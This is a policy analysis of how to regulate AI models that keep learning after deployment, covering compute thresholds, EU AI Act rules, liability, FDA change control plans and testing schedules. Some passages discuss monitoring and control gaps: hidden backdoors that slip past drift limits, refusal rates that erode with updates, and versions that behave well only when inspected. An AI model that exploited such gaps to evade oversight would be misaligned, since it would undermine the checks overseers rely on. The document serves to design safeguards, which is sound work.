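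### Which computation belongs in the total

There is no agreed standard for measuring training computation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that the usual estimate includes only the final pre-training run. That estimate would leave out all learning while the model is in use. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that a narrow count gives developers a reason to move work into whatever category is exempt. They would count all the computation a developer uses to create a model, including preparing data and training versions that it later abandons.

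They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. Part of the model's training was distillation from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, and the figure left out the cost of training R1. Casper and colleagues would include the teacher model's training, but the European guidelines leave it out. The two approaches also differ on other points:

| Computation | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
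|---|---|---|
| Updates to the weights | Counted | Counted |
| Private training data generated by a model, including discarded attempts | Counted | Counted |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Not counted | Counted |
| Training an open model that another developer released and this one builds on | Counted | Not counted |
| Failed experiments that only taught the staff something | Not counted | Counted if part of developing the model |

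The treatment of open models matters for a company like Cursor, which started from weights that Moonshot had released. Casper and colleagues would exempt Moonshot's computation from the count because anyone can obtain the model for free and the history of open models is often hard to trace. They would allow regulators to count the earlier computation if the same developer had released the model recently. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished model and leave the first half of its training out of the count. They also note that a little extra training can substantially alter a highly capable model, so regulators may want a special rule for open models that have already passed a threshold.

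Rollouts that a developer generates specifically for training should count under both approaches. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100, because it needed them to find the 10. In one of Chen and colleagues' RL runs, the system discarded 60 per cent of its rollouts. If the slower learner in the earlier example produced its data this way, counting the rollouts would cut the time to add 10²⁵ operations from 5.9 years to 3.2.

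Neither approach directly addresses rollouts that a model makes while serving customers. Casper and colleagues count the creation of training data but exclude "operations", and a customer's session can be both. The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities, which seems to include the computation used in sessions that the provider trains on. But if the provider picks the most informative sessions from all its customers' sessions, then by analogy with the 100 samples it might have to count every one.

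The choice makes a large difference. Suppose a service processes 1 trillion tokens a day for customers and trains on 5 billion of them every five hours. These are the times to add 10²⁵ operations under three ways of counting:

| Computation counted | Time |
|---|---|
| The updates alone | 5.9 years |
| The updates and the customer sessions used in them | 4.5 years |
| The updates and everything processed for customers | 146 days |

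Counting every user session toward a threshold would raise a model's total as it became more popular, even though most sessions leave the weights unchanged and would have taken place if the provider never trained on them. Leaving out every session would let a developer avoid counting its rollouts by having customers produce them. Counting only the sessions that contribute to an update is probably the best of the three options, and it doesn't penalise a provider for having many users.

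Casper and colleagues also want developers to submit itemised reports that outsiders can audit. A regulator could then see the updates, simulated rollouts and customer sessions separately, and apply a different rule later if the first proved unsuitable.

They would exempt training done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers have no reason to cut back on it. Live updates would seldom qualify, because they are usually also meant to make the model more useful.

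A separate threshold based on cost would help less for a model that keeps learning than in ordinary training. Casper and colleagues propose one because developers can replace computation with expensive data from people, which a count of operations doesn't include. But users of a coding product give their reactions for free, so a model could learn from millions of human judgements that add little to its cost or computation.

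### Longer reasoning is a separate problem

Training thresholds can fail even if a model never learns after release. Ord points out that a developer can improve results by letting the same model reason for longer. As a rule of thumb, using ten times as much computation per answer helps about as much as using five times as much (10^0.7) in pre-training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual computation per answer would then perform like one trained with about 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or nearly 10²⁷, operations. Its training computation would still be below both the European and the American thresholds.

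The rule of thumb has limits. Longer reasoning helps most with long tasks and with problems whose answers a computer can check. Many methods stop improving after a certain point, but developers have been raising that point quickly. Ord cites OpenAI's o3, which used 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

Long reasoning doesn't change a model's weights, so evaluators can anticipate much of the gain from it by giving the frozen model a large computing budget before release. The gain also disappears when the operator reduces the budget. But if a model's weights change as it learns, testing it with a large budget won't show what it will learn from next month's users, and it will keep what it has learned even when it answers quickly.

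Counting the computation used for answers toward the threshold would be awkward, because the same model would be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord considers a lower threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from long reasoning, but notes that it would be more complicated and less clear-cut. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the European threshold, the revoked American executive order and the emerging British rules, and found that none imposes duties based on computation used at inference. Ansari would keep training thresholds as an initial filter and add controls on how companies run their models.

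### High-risk systems that continue to learn

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and life insurance. These rules depend on what the system is for, regardless of how much computation went into it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment.

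The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, changes to such a system do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the assessment must have covered those changes. American regulators of medical devices take a similar approach.

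For example, the provider of a tool that prices life insurance could plan to retrain it every month on new claims. The plan might set a maximum error and a maximum difference in price between otherwise similar applicants. Retraining within those limits would not require another assessment, but using the tool to decide whether to pay claims would, because that is a new purpose. Such a plan is harder to write for a general-purpose assistant, because its provider cannot list everything it might learn.

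Article 15(4) of the Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect the data it later learns from. Providers must design learning systems to prevent these loops as far as possible and to deal with any that remain. If the pricing tool overcharges people in one district, for example, healthy customers there may switch to a cheaper insurer, while those with serious illnesses stay because nobody else will cover them. The tool then learns from more expensive claims in that district and raises its prices again.

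In most of these sensitive areas, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it would both write the plan for future learning and judge whether the plan was adequate. Some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need an independent assessor.

These rules do not apply yet. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed the rules, came into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) says the delay allows time to prepare technical standards. The omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's page still shows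 the earlier wording, so the exception for learning systems may differ in detail from that wording when it takes effect.

### Who is liable for what a model learns

An insurance tool is also the main example in Wilf-Townsend's discussion of liability. A developer takes effective precautions to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the resulting tool for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

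Each of them is arguably at fault. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent probably didn't know it was happening and had no way to test for it. The developer knows most about how models learn, but its own version did not discriminate. The software company chose to adapt a general model to an industry with particular legal risks, and might have been expected to watch for them.

The developer of a frozen model usually has both the expertise and the control, so the developer is an obvious target for regulation. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning in use could change this by giving users the power to alter a model permanently, though few of them could evaluate the result. Developers would keep their expertise but lose some control, so it might be harder to hold them liable. Rules that focus on a developer's overall conduct instead of on a particular model would also be weaker, because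 important changes would happen after the developer had finished its work. There is a strong argument for holding users responsible when they intentionally change a model to break the law, but they may be hard to find or unable to pay.

The argument is much weaker if the developer hosts the model. The agent would supply the experience, but the developer would decide whether the model learned from it, how large each update could be and which tests a new version had to pass. The developer could also save earlier versions and restore one if something went wrong. In the insurance case, it could give every new version pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's race and reject any version that priced them differently. It would need subtler tests to catch discrimination through related information, such as a postcode, but the agent could hardly run those tests.

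Cursor's live retraining is centralised in this way. It would make little sense to blame an individual programmer for Composer's habit of asking too many questions, because only Cursor could detect and correct it.

Wilf-Townsend leaves open whether companies will continue to host models that learn. They probably will host the most capable ones, because private copies are expensive to run and developers want to protect their weights. The Commission's emphasis on control over the weights supports keeping the main regulatory duties with the host. But its guidelines do not cover liability law, so a court would have to rely on other law to decide who should compensate the agent's clients.

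Even with central hosting, the software company should bear more of the liability if it chose the training data and told the developer not to inspect them. It may also know insurance law better than the developer and be able to write better tests. If the agent ran an open model on an office computer, both companies might be unable to see or reverse the changes, and Wilf-Townsend's concern would apply in full.

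## The US Food and Drug Administration: approving changes in advance

The United States has an older counterpart to the European Union's exception for changes that a provider plans at the first assessment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it diagnoses or treats disease, and many such devices need FDA authorisation before a company can sell them. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan describing how it intends to change the software and test each change. Once the FDA has authorised the device and the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again.

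### Locked and adaptive algorithms

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, introduced the idea of using such plans for learning software. It distinguishes locked algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input and do not change with use, from adaptive algorithms, which change their behaviour through a defined learning process. An adaptive algorithm might therefore give a different result for the same scan next month. By this definition, Cursor's Composer is adaptive, even though each version stays unchanged for a few hours.

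The devices that the FDA had authorised by 2019 were typically locked. A manufacturer that retrained one usually needed a new review if the change significantly affected performance or safety, which would have made frequent learning impractical. The FDA proposed that manufacturers define a "region of potential changes" around the original device and explain how they would control the risks within it. Some changes would always fall outside this region, such as adding melanoma diagnosis to a program that uses skin images to manage the healing of scars.

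The FDA thought it might need new legal powers to approve changes in advance, and Congress provided them in December 2022. Under the statute, a manufacturer can make a change without a new submission if the change is consistent with an authorised plan and the device keeps its intended use. The FDA can also require the manufacturer to notify the agency or users if the device stops working as intended under the plan. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, officials pointed out that the law covers every type of device, not just software, and that plans are optional.

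The FDA gives detailed advice in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025. Unlike the statute, this guidance is not binding. Other countries may take a similar approach, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published its own final document on these plans in August 2026. IMDRF (2026) presents the plans as a way to avoid delaying useful updates to patients.

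### What a plan contains

A plan begins by describing the proposed modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining to raise accuracy or adding compatibility with another scanner. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software or a person will release each update, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

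The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect new data, retrain the system, test each update against set pass marks, and release it. The developers must not train on the test data. If an update misses its pass mark and the manufacturer cannot trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, it records the failure and does not release the update.

The last part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes combined. Two updates that are harmless individually might cause problems together, for instance if one makes the software more sensitive and the other gives it noisier images.

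The FDA illustrates the boundary with imaginary devices:

| Device | Change within the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care software that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity close to the original | Claiming that it can now predict instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Running on more smartphones with good enough cameras | Using heat-sensing cameras, or giving results directly to patients |
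| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different standard from the one in the plan |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

The ventilator example shows that a manufacturer must make the planned change using the planned method. A significant departure from the plan generally makes the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized or seek a court order against the manufacturer.

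The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the current one and the original, to guard against gradual decline. Most AI devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to a device already authorised. If that older device has a plan, the statute similarly requires the comparison to use the version from before any changes made under the plan. This prevents changes that the FDA has not reviewed from becoming the standard for the next product.

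### Fibresolve: what may change and by how much

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans of the lungs. It helps specialists diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, before they resort to invasive tests such as a biopsy. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and doctors may not use it to rule the disease out.

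The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* gives the results of the original test on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Among the 137 patients whose scans were detailed enough for the approved use, the software flagged 55 per cent of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly did not flag 82 per cent of those without it (its specificity). A panel of experts working without biopsies reached 20 and 95 per cent. The FDA disagreed with how Imvaria had set its targets and found only a "small probable benefit", but authorised the device on the basis that specialists would review its results.

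Imvaria later applied to add a plan, and the FDA (2025) cleared it on 7 November 2025. The plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, train it on new data, and add other inputs as long as the software still uses the scan. An updated version must perform about as well as the previous one or better, and pass the same kinds of statistical test as the original did.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, report the first published update. Imvaria's chief executive is one of the paper's authors. Version 2 adds a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. The company tested it on the same 300 patients:

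| | Version 1 (%) | Version 2 (%) | Change in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0 | 44.6 | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6 | 88.0 | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The protocol required Imvaria to show that version 2 was unlikely to be worse than version 1 by more than 10 percentage points. Both confidence intervals lie well above −10, so the update met the condition. Version 2 found three more of the 83 patients with the disease, but the gains are small enough to be chance. A margin of 10 points is generous for software that misses more than half of cases, but the protocol also sets fixed minimums of 30 per cent for sensitivity and 80 per cent for specificity, so a long series of permitted losses cannot take the software below those levels.

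The two versions gave different answers for about 10 of the 300 patients, so doctors need to know which version produced a report. The FDA recommends that manufacturers use the labelling to tell users about the plan and, after an update, to describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. Manufacturers should also explain in the protocol how they will inform users.

A manufacturer can reverse a bad update only if it has kept the old version and knows when to return to it. The FDA asks whether manufacturers will have a plan for this "if applicable", but does not require one. Imvaria runs Fibresolve in the cloud and still uses version 1 for patients without a breathing test, so it could in principle send every scan back to that version. This would not correct reports that doctors had already acted on, so the FDA suggests that manufacturers consider rerunning earlier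 patients' data and telling those patients about any important difference.

### How many devices have plans, and whether any learn by themselves

The FDA authorised 168 AI devices in 2024, of which 28 had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 977 authorisations between January 2023 and June 2026. If one in six of those had a plan, the total would be about 160, but the share may well have changed since the final guidance appeared.

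Some plans cover products used outside hospitals. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?* describes a plan that defines permitted changes to the algorithms in the Apple Watch feature that looks for irregular heart rhythms. Citeline also quotes a complaint that the public can learn little about what most plans contain, though the FDA's public database does record whether a device has one.

The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software releases its own updates, and it advises manufacturers to set clear limits on them. But when the final guidance came out in December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices on the market were locked. No authorised device yet appears to learn continuously without a person releasing each update. In practice, the FDA has experience approving occasional updates in advance, and Fibresolve's took place under close human control. Cursor's five-hour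 update cycle is much faster than any the FDA is known to have supervised this way.

### Performance can change even when the software does not

A locked device may become less accurate because the conditions in which it is used change. Hospitals buy new scanners, doctors revise their definitions of a disease, and different patients arrive. The scans in Fibresolve's test dated from 2005 to 2018, and the guidelines for diagnosing the disease without a biopsy changed in 2022. The FDA therefore doubted that the results would hold for modern patients. It required Imvaria to study the device's performance on modern scans after release and update the labelling.

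Results can also differ greatly between sets of patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that version 1 had a sensitivity of 67 per cent on the data used to check it during development, but 41 per cent on the 300 test patients, who came from other sites. Poorer scans probably explain some of the gap, because sensitivity was 55 per cent on the detailed scans in the test set. The drop was between sites rather than over time, but a change in a hospital's patients or equipment could have a similar effect.

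The comparison of versions 1 and 2 does not resolve the FDA's doubts. Testing both on the same old scans made the comparison fair, but it cannot show how well either version works in a hospital today. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a device works worse for some groups, because only 26 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 reported patients' race or ethnicity.

These findings weaken the assumption that freezing a model keeps it safe. A frozen model will keep making the same kinds of error after conditions change, and retraining may correct them. In the FDA's guidance, a shift in the data is one possible trigger for retraining.

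### What could carry over to general-purpose models

The update protocol would be the most useful part to borrow. Cursor chooses its own release tests and pass marks. Under an FDA-style protocol, it would agree on both with a regulator before seeing any results. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, a coding agent's refusals fell by 45 percentage points. Even a margin as generous as Fibresolve's would have blocked that agent, provided the protocol covered memory as well as weights.

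A fixed test set could also work for general-purpose models, with some changes. These models are easier to test, because a computer can put thousands of questions to a new version within hours, while Fibresolve's test relied on lung tissue from 284 of its 300 patients. But a developer that updates every five hours would use the test 1,752 times a year. If every version were just bad enough that it should fail, and the test wrongly passed 5 per cent of such versions, about 88 would pass each year. The developer would also gradually fit the model to the test by keeping the updates that happened to score well, even if it never trained the model on the questions.

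An independent body could hold the questions and replace some of them regularly. The developer could still compare later versions with the original model by running a saved copy of the original on the new questions. Hospitals could similarly test Fibresolve's first version on modern scans, though they would have to wait for reliable diagnoses.

Rollback is easy to adopt for a model that runs on the developer's own machines. A regulator could require the developer to keep old versions, decide in advance which results would trigger a return to one, and practise switching back. Few users would read four or five update notices a day, so a monthly summary, with a version number on each answer, would be more practical.

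### Where the analogy fails

The FDA's system depends on each device having a stated use. Fibresolve helps specialists with one disease, so an official can tell that a version for diagnosing lung cancer would be a different product. But people use a general-purpose assistant for programming, legal questions, companionship and much else. Almost anything it learned would fall within its intended use, so a rule against changing that use would prohibit very little.

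In the FDA's intensive-care example, a manufacturer retrains its software to improve detection and discovers that the software can now predict instability. The plan did not include this ability, so the manufacturer must go back to the FDA before advertising it. This works because the software does only what its interface and instructions allow. But if a chatbot became able to help design a dangerous virus, its users could try to use that ability whether or not the developer had noticed it.

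Accuracy is also harder to define. Doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had pulmonary fibrosis, and two percentages summarise most of what matters about the software's answers. No comparable standard exists for a good business plan or a suitable reply to an upset teenager. A developer can measure narrower things, such as the share of malicious requests a model refuses, but passing those tests is weak evidence of how the model will behave in situations nobody thought to test.

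For the same reason, the developer could not write a proper description of modifications. Imvaria listed three kinds of change and made one of them. Cursor never intended Composer to develop a habit of asking too many questions, so it would not have listed that change. An impact assessment also cannot cover changes that nobody has foreseen.

The FDA also has a power that most AI regulators lack. A company usually needs its permission to sell a medical device of any significant risk, so a plan benefits the company by sparing it later reviews. California's SB 53 requires reports about frontier models but no approval before release, so a developer there can already update its model without approval and would gain nothing from a voluntary plan except perhaps its customers' trust. To get similar cooperation, a government would have to make plans compulsory or start requiring approval.

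The approach best fits narrow products built on general-purpose models. A tool that only drafts radiology reports could have a stated use, a test set and a list of permitted changes, even if the underlying model can do far more. Its maker would need to control when that model changed, or at least keep the old version until the new one had passed the test. A plan for the general-purpose model itself would have to focus on what must stay the same.

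## Proposals to replace the single test before release

Unlike a manufacturer with a change control plan, the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list in advance everything the model may learn, so most proposals for supervising such models rely on further checks after release. To compare them, suppose that a developer like Cursor updates one shared model five times a day. A quick automatic test takes an hour. A full test, in which experts try to draw dangerous abilities out of the model, takes two weeks, during which the developer could release 70 versions.

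### Monthly or quarterly inspections

Dwarkesh Patel suggests that governments inspect AI companies every month or quarter, because there will no longer be a distinct moment between training and release. In the example, monthly inspections would be 150 versions apart and quarterly ones about 455.

Inspections are best at finding faults that build up slowly, such as a decline in refusals. They would do little about a fault that appears and causes harm within a few weeks. Inspectors could also examine the developer's usage statistics, which revealed Composer's growing habit of asking questions. A developer that knew the date of an inspection could put an unusually well-behaved version into service beforehand, so inspectors should choose saved versions at random from the developer's records.

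Anthropic's experience suggests that three months is a short interval for thorough testing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, originally required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round three days late, which gave its staff time to improve their methods. The company then extended the interval to six months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reports that the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over more comprehensive ones.

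Patel also argues against fixing safety rules in law now, because nobody knows what the technology will look like even in a year and a law could entrench an outdated method. The companies' own rules have changed quickly. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since September 2023, and OpenAI was rewriting its equivalent in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

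But this is mainly an argument against writing a particular test or interval into a statute. A law could require developers to keep their safety evidence up to date and let a regulator adjust the details. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European AI Act, so if the matter is left to companies, gaps in their frameworks may carry over into later laws.

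### Drift limits and update logs

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several measures for models that learn in use, but considers none of them fully developed. One is a drift limit, which would require the developer to keep the model within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation.

The proposal does not say how to measure the distance. Comparing weights is easy but can mislead. Shao and colleagues' coding agent, for example, stopped refusing many requests although its weights had not changed. Comparing behaviour, such as how often each version refuses malicious requests or writes insecure code, would be more useful. A limit on changes in Composer's editing rate would have flagged its needless questions. But no limit would catch a change in something nobody measured, and a well-hidden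 backdoor would leave ordinary behaviour unchanged.

The Initiative also proposes detailed logs of what a model has learned from use. These would help investigators trace a bad update, though they wouldn't prevent one. If Cursor discovered a backdoor, it could use the logs to look for the sessions that planted it, return to a checkpoint from before that update, and retrain without those sessions.

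This works only if the records still exist. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and that Google's cloud service has a standard retention period of 90 days. With a full test every quarter, a fault could be 105 days old when the results arrived, so a developer would need to keep its training records for longer than these logs are kept.

### Keeping part of the system fixed

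The Initiative also suggests separating stable components, which contain the safety behaviour, from components that learn. Composer could then learn a new programming language without putting its refusals at risk. Present models have no such separation, and Patel points out that almost all current methods for making models behave well were designed for frozen weights. Freezing some layers keeps their weights fixed but may not preserve their effect, because the layers that still learn can change the frozen layers' inputs or what happens to their outputs.

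A separate filter is more practical. Anthropic uses classifiers, models that screen conversations for dangerous content such as help with biological weapons. Retraining the main model would not change the classifier, which could still block requests that the main model no longer refused. The classifier would not stop Composer from asking needless questions or writing code with a subtle security hole, since neither looks like forbidden content. The filter also has to change over time. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic expected to update its classifiers regularly as it found new harmful patterns.

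The Initiative hopes that interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could eventually show whether safety mechanisms survive an update. If researchers found 50 internal features that produce refusals, a developer could check those 50 after every update instead of trying thousands of prompts. The check might also detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. But existing methods mostly describe a fixed model. An update could move refusal to other features, which would cause a false alarm, or it could leave all 50 intact but create a way around them, which the check would miss.

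### Continuous certification

Under continuous certification, a regulator would watch a model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. Such a regulator could have seen the drop in Composer's editing rate as soon as Cursor did, and asked for an explanation within days.

OpenAI already does something similar for models used inside the company. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* lists alignment tests and close monitoring as controls on internal use. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and monitored everything the model did, including its written reasoning. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

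Extending this to the public would also expose customers' conversations. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. A regulator could instead ask for aggregate figures, such as the share of requests the model refused each day. These would reveal a broad change in behaviour without showing anyone's code, but would hide rare events, such as a backdoor that an attacker used only once.

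### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in 2025 for entity-based regulation, which places duties on an AI company as a whole. Officials would examine how the company protects its weights, approves changes and responds to incidents, and would not have to decide whether each of 1,825 versions a year was a new model. At Cursor, they could ask who may alter Composer's reward, whether anyone tracks refusals, and which test results would block a release. The answers would expose a developer that checked only whether its model was still good at programming.

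A company can follow sound procedures and still produce an unsafe model. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not what the results were. A company could pass such a review while its model was becoming less likely to refuse harmful requests. Rules for the largest developers might also not have covered Cursor before SpaceX bought it, although Cursor was already retraining models on data from its users.

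Wilf-Townsend objects that users may change the model after the developer has finished its work. This objection applies mainly when users hold the weights. When a company hosts the model, as with Composer, each update is part of the company's conduct.

Wilf-Townsend suggests that regulators might respond by controlling how developers let their models change. OpenAI has moved towards this idea. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. For live retraining, one document could cover hundreds of updates by describing the reward, the data and the conditions for stopping. Cursor would have had to revise such a document each time it corrected the reward.

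### When company frameworks require another test

Developers' safety frameworks already set conditions for retesting a model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early frameworks typically called for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The table also includes Google DeepMind's first framework (2024).

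| Framework | Main triggers for another assessment | Effect of small daily updates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated post-training improvements | Assessment after six months at the latest |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk report every three to six months; extra analysis of a significantly more capable model | Covered by the regular report; extra analysis only if gains build up |
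| OpenAI, April 2025 | Unexpectedly significant rise in capability from an incremental update | Usually none |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Material change in risk; decision every six months on whether to update the model's report | A decision, but not necessarily a full test |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | Evaluation after three months |

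Effective compute combines the amount of training computation with improvements in training methods, so twice the computation used twice as efficiently counts as a fourfold rise. Under Anthropic's 2024 rule, a model receiving small updates would normally have reached the six-month limit before its effective compute rose fourfold. The earlier example model, which learns from 5 billion tokens every five hours, would take about five years to reach a fourfold rise without better methods. It would have reached the six-month limit after about 910 versions.

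Anthropic's current policy compares a new public model with all the models whose risks it has already analysed, so many small gains in capability can add up and trigger a new analysis. But a public model that lost its refusals without becoming more capable would not trigger one, and would not be covered until the next regular report. That report may describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication, which in the example is another 150 versions.

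OpenAI's 2025 framework has a circular rule for small updates. It requires testing only if a model has improved unexpectedly, but the company needs some kind of test to find that out. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report criticism from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. The framework does provide for quick automated evaluations, backed by slower "deep dives" with outside experts or laboratory studies. Running the quick evaluations on every update would largely remove the circularity.

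OpenAI's 2026 framework allows lighter tests for updated models but doesn't promise them. It also exempts a model's report from updates if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. A developer that released a slightly better version every few hours could use this exemption indefinitely, if each version counted as a more capable model.

### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Any of these proposals would need tools for watching a model in use and intervening when something goes wrong. Ansari examined twenty such tools: six for monitoring, seven for verifying what an operator reports, and seven for enforcement. They include request logs, filters on a model's output, and ways to suspend a model or restore an earlier version.

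Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon:

| Readiness | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or expansion | 2 |
| Requires research | Key parts are missing and may take five to ten years | 2 |
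| Speculative | No working version exists for this purpose | 1 |

When the evidence was uncertain, Ansari chose the less optimistic rating. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms independently, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic about the other two.

The commercial components in the first category exist, but a regulator could not necessarily rely on them. For example, several providers offer tools that report how a model performed in an evaluation, but none signs the results in a way that would let an outsider detect tampering. The ability to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer is still in the near-term and research categories. For now, an outsider mostly has to trust the developer about which version a customer used.

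Ansari also assessed each mechanism against developers, operators, users and people who retrain models, each with low, medium or high capability. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against a low-capability user, but only three against a highly capable one. Seventeen were inadequate against a state that operated the model itself, and the other three gave only partial protection, because nearly all twenty depend on the operator's cooperation. The mechanisms could help a government supervise a company like Cursor, but a treaty between rival states would also need independent evidence, such as hardware monitoring.

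Someone who retrains a model can remove the safeguards inside it, while filters and access controls outside the model may remain in place. Retraining a model while it is in use could remove the internal safeguards by accident, which is a good reason to keep some safeguards outside the weights.

### A testing schedule for five updates a day

The developer in the example could not fully test every version before release and still learn from its users at this pace. Each update depends on users' reactions to the previous version, so a two-week wait for testing would cut the number of updates from 1,825 a year to 26, even if the developer ran many tests at once.

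The one-hour test fits into the 4.8 hours between releases. The developer could use it on every version and give a saved copy to experts for a full test from time to time, while the live model continued to learn. By the time a full test finished, the live model would already be 70 updates ahead. It would then move further away until the next results arrived:

| A full test starts every | Updates between full tests | Most updates since the latest version with full results | Share of the time spent on full tests |
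|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 70 | 140 | 100% |
| 30 days | 150 | 220 | 47% |
| 13 weeks | 455 | 525 | 15% |
| 26 weeks | 910 | 980 | 8% |

A drift trigger would let the developer run a full test ahead of schedule. Suppose the fully tested version refuses 95 per cent of malicious requests, and the quick test contains 1,000 such requests. Chance would typically move a score by about 0.7 percentage points, so the developer sets the trigger at 92 per cent. If every update lowered the true rate by 0.02 points, the model would set off the trigger within about 150 updates, or 30 days, and probably sooner because scores vary. Without the trigger, the rate could fall by 10.5 points before the results of the next quarterly test.

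The quick test would also catch a sudden, large drop in refusals before release. The developer should also set triggers for rises in dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in other people's software, because a model can become more dangerous while refusing as often as before.

When a trigger goes off, the developer should stop releasing updates and return to an earlier version until the full test is complete. Otherwise, another 70 versions could reach users while the experts work. Ansari's taxonomy includes a staged update process in which the developer validates a new version, tries it in isolation, runs it alongside the old one, decides whether to release it, and keeps the ability to roll it back. The developer could run a short form of this process before each release.

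The full test should also reflect how customers use the model. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi recommends testing for dangerous abilities with the largest reasoning budget that customers can use. If the developer raised that budget between full tests, the results could become outdated even if the model itself had not been updated.

Composer's developer could feasibly combine quick tests on every version, drift triggers and a full test every quarter. Anthropic's difficulty with a three-month interval suggests that monthly full tests would be hard to sustain. With quarterly tests, however, the model could gain an ability that only experts would find, and up to 525 updates could pass between full tests. That risk may be acceptable while live retraining improves a model by a few per cent. If learning in use began to produce large gains, the developer would need to update less often or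 wait for full tests.

### Keeping tests out of the training data

A model that is tested often may learn from the tests. A developer like Cursor can prevent the most direct form of this by testing a saved copy, whose weights stay fixed, and keeping the results out of the live model's training data.

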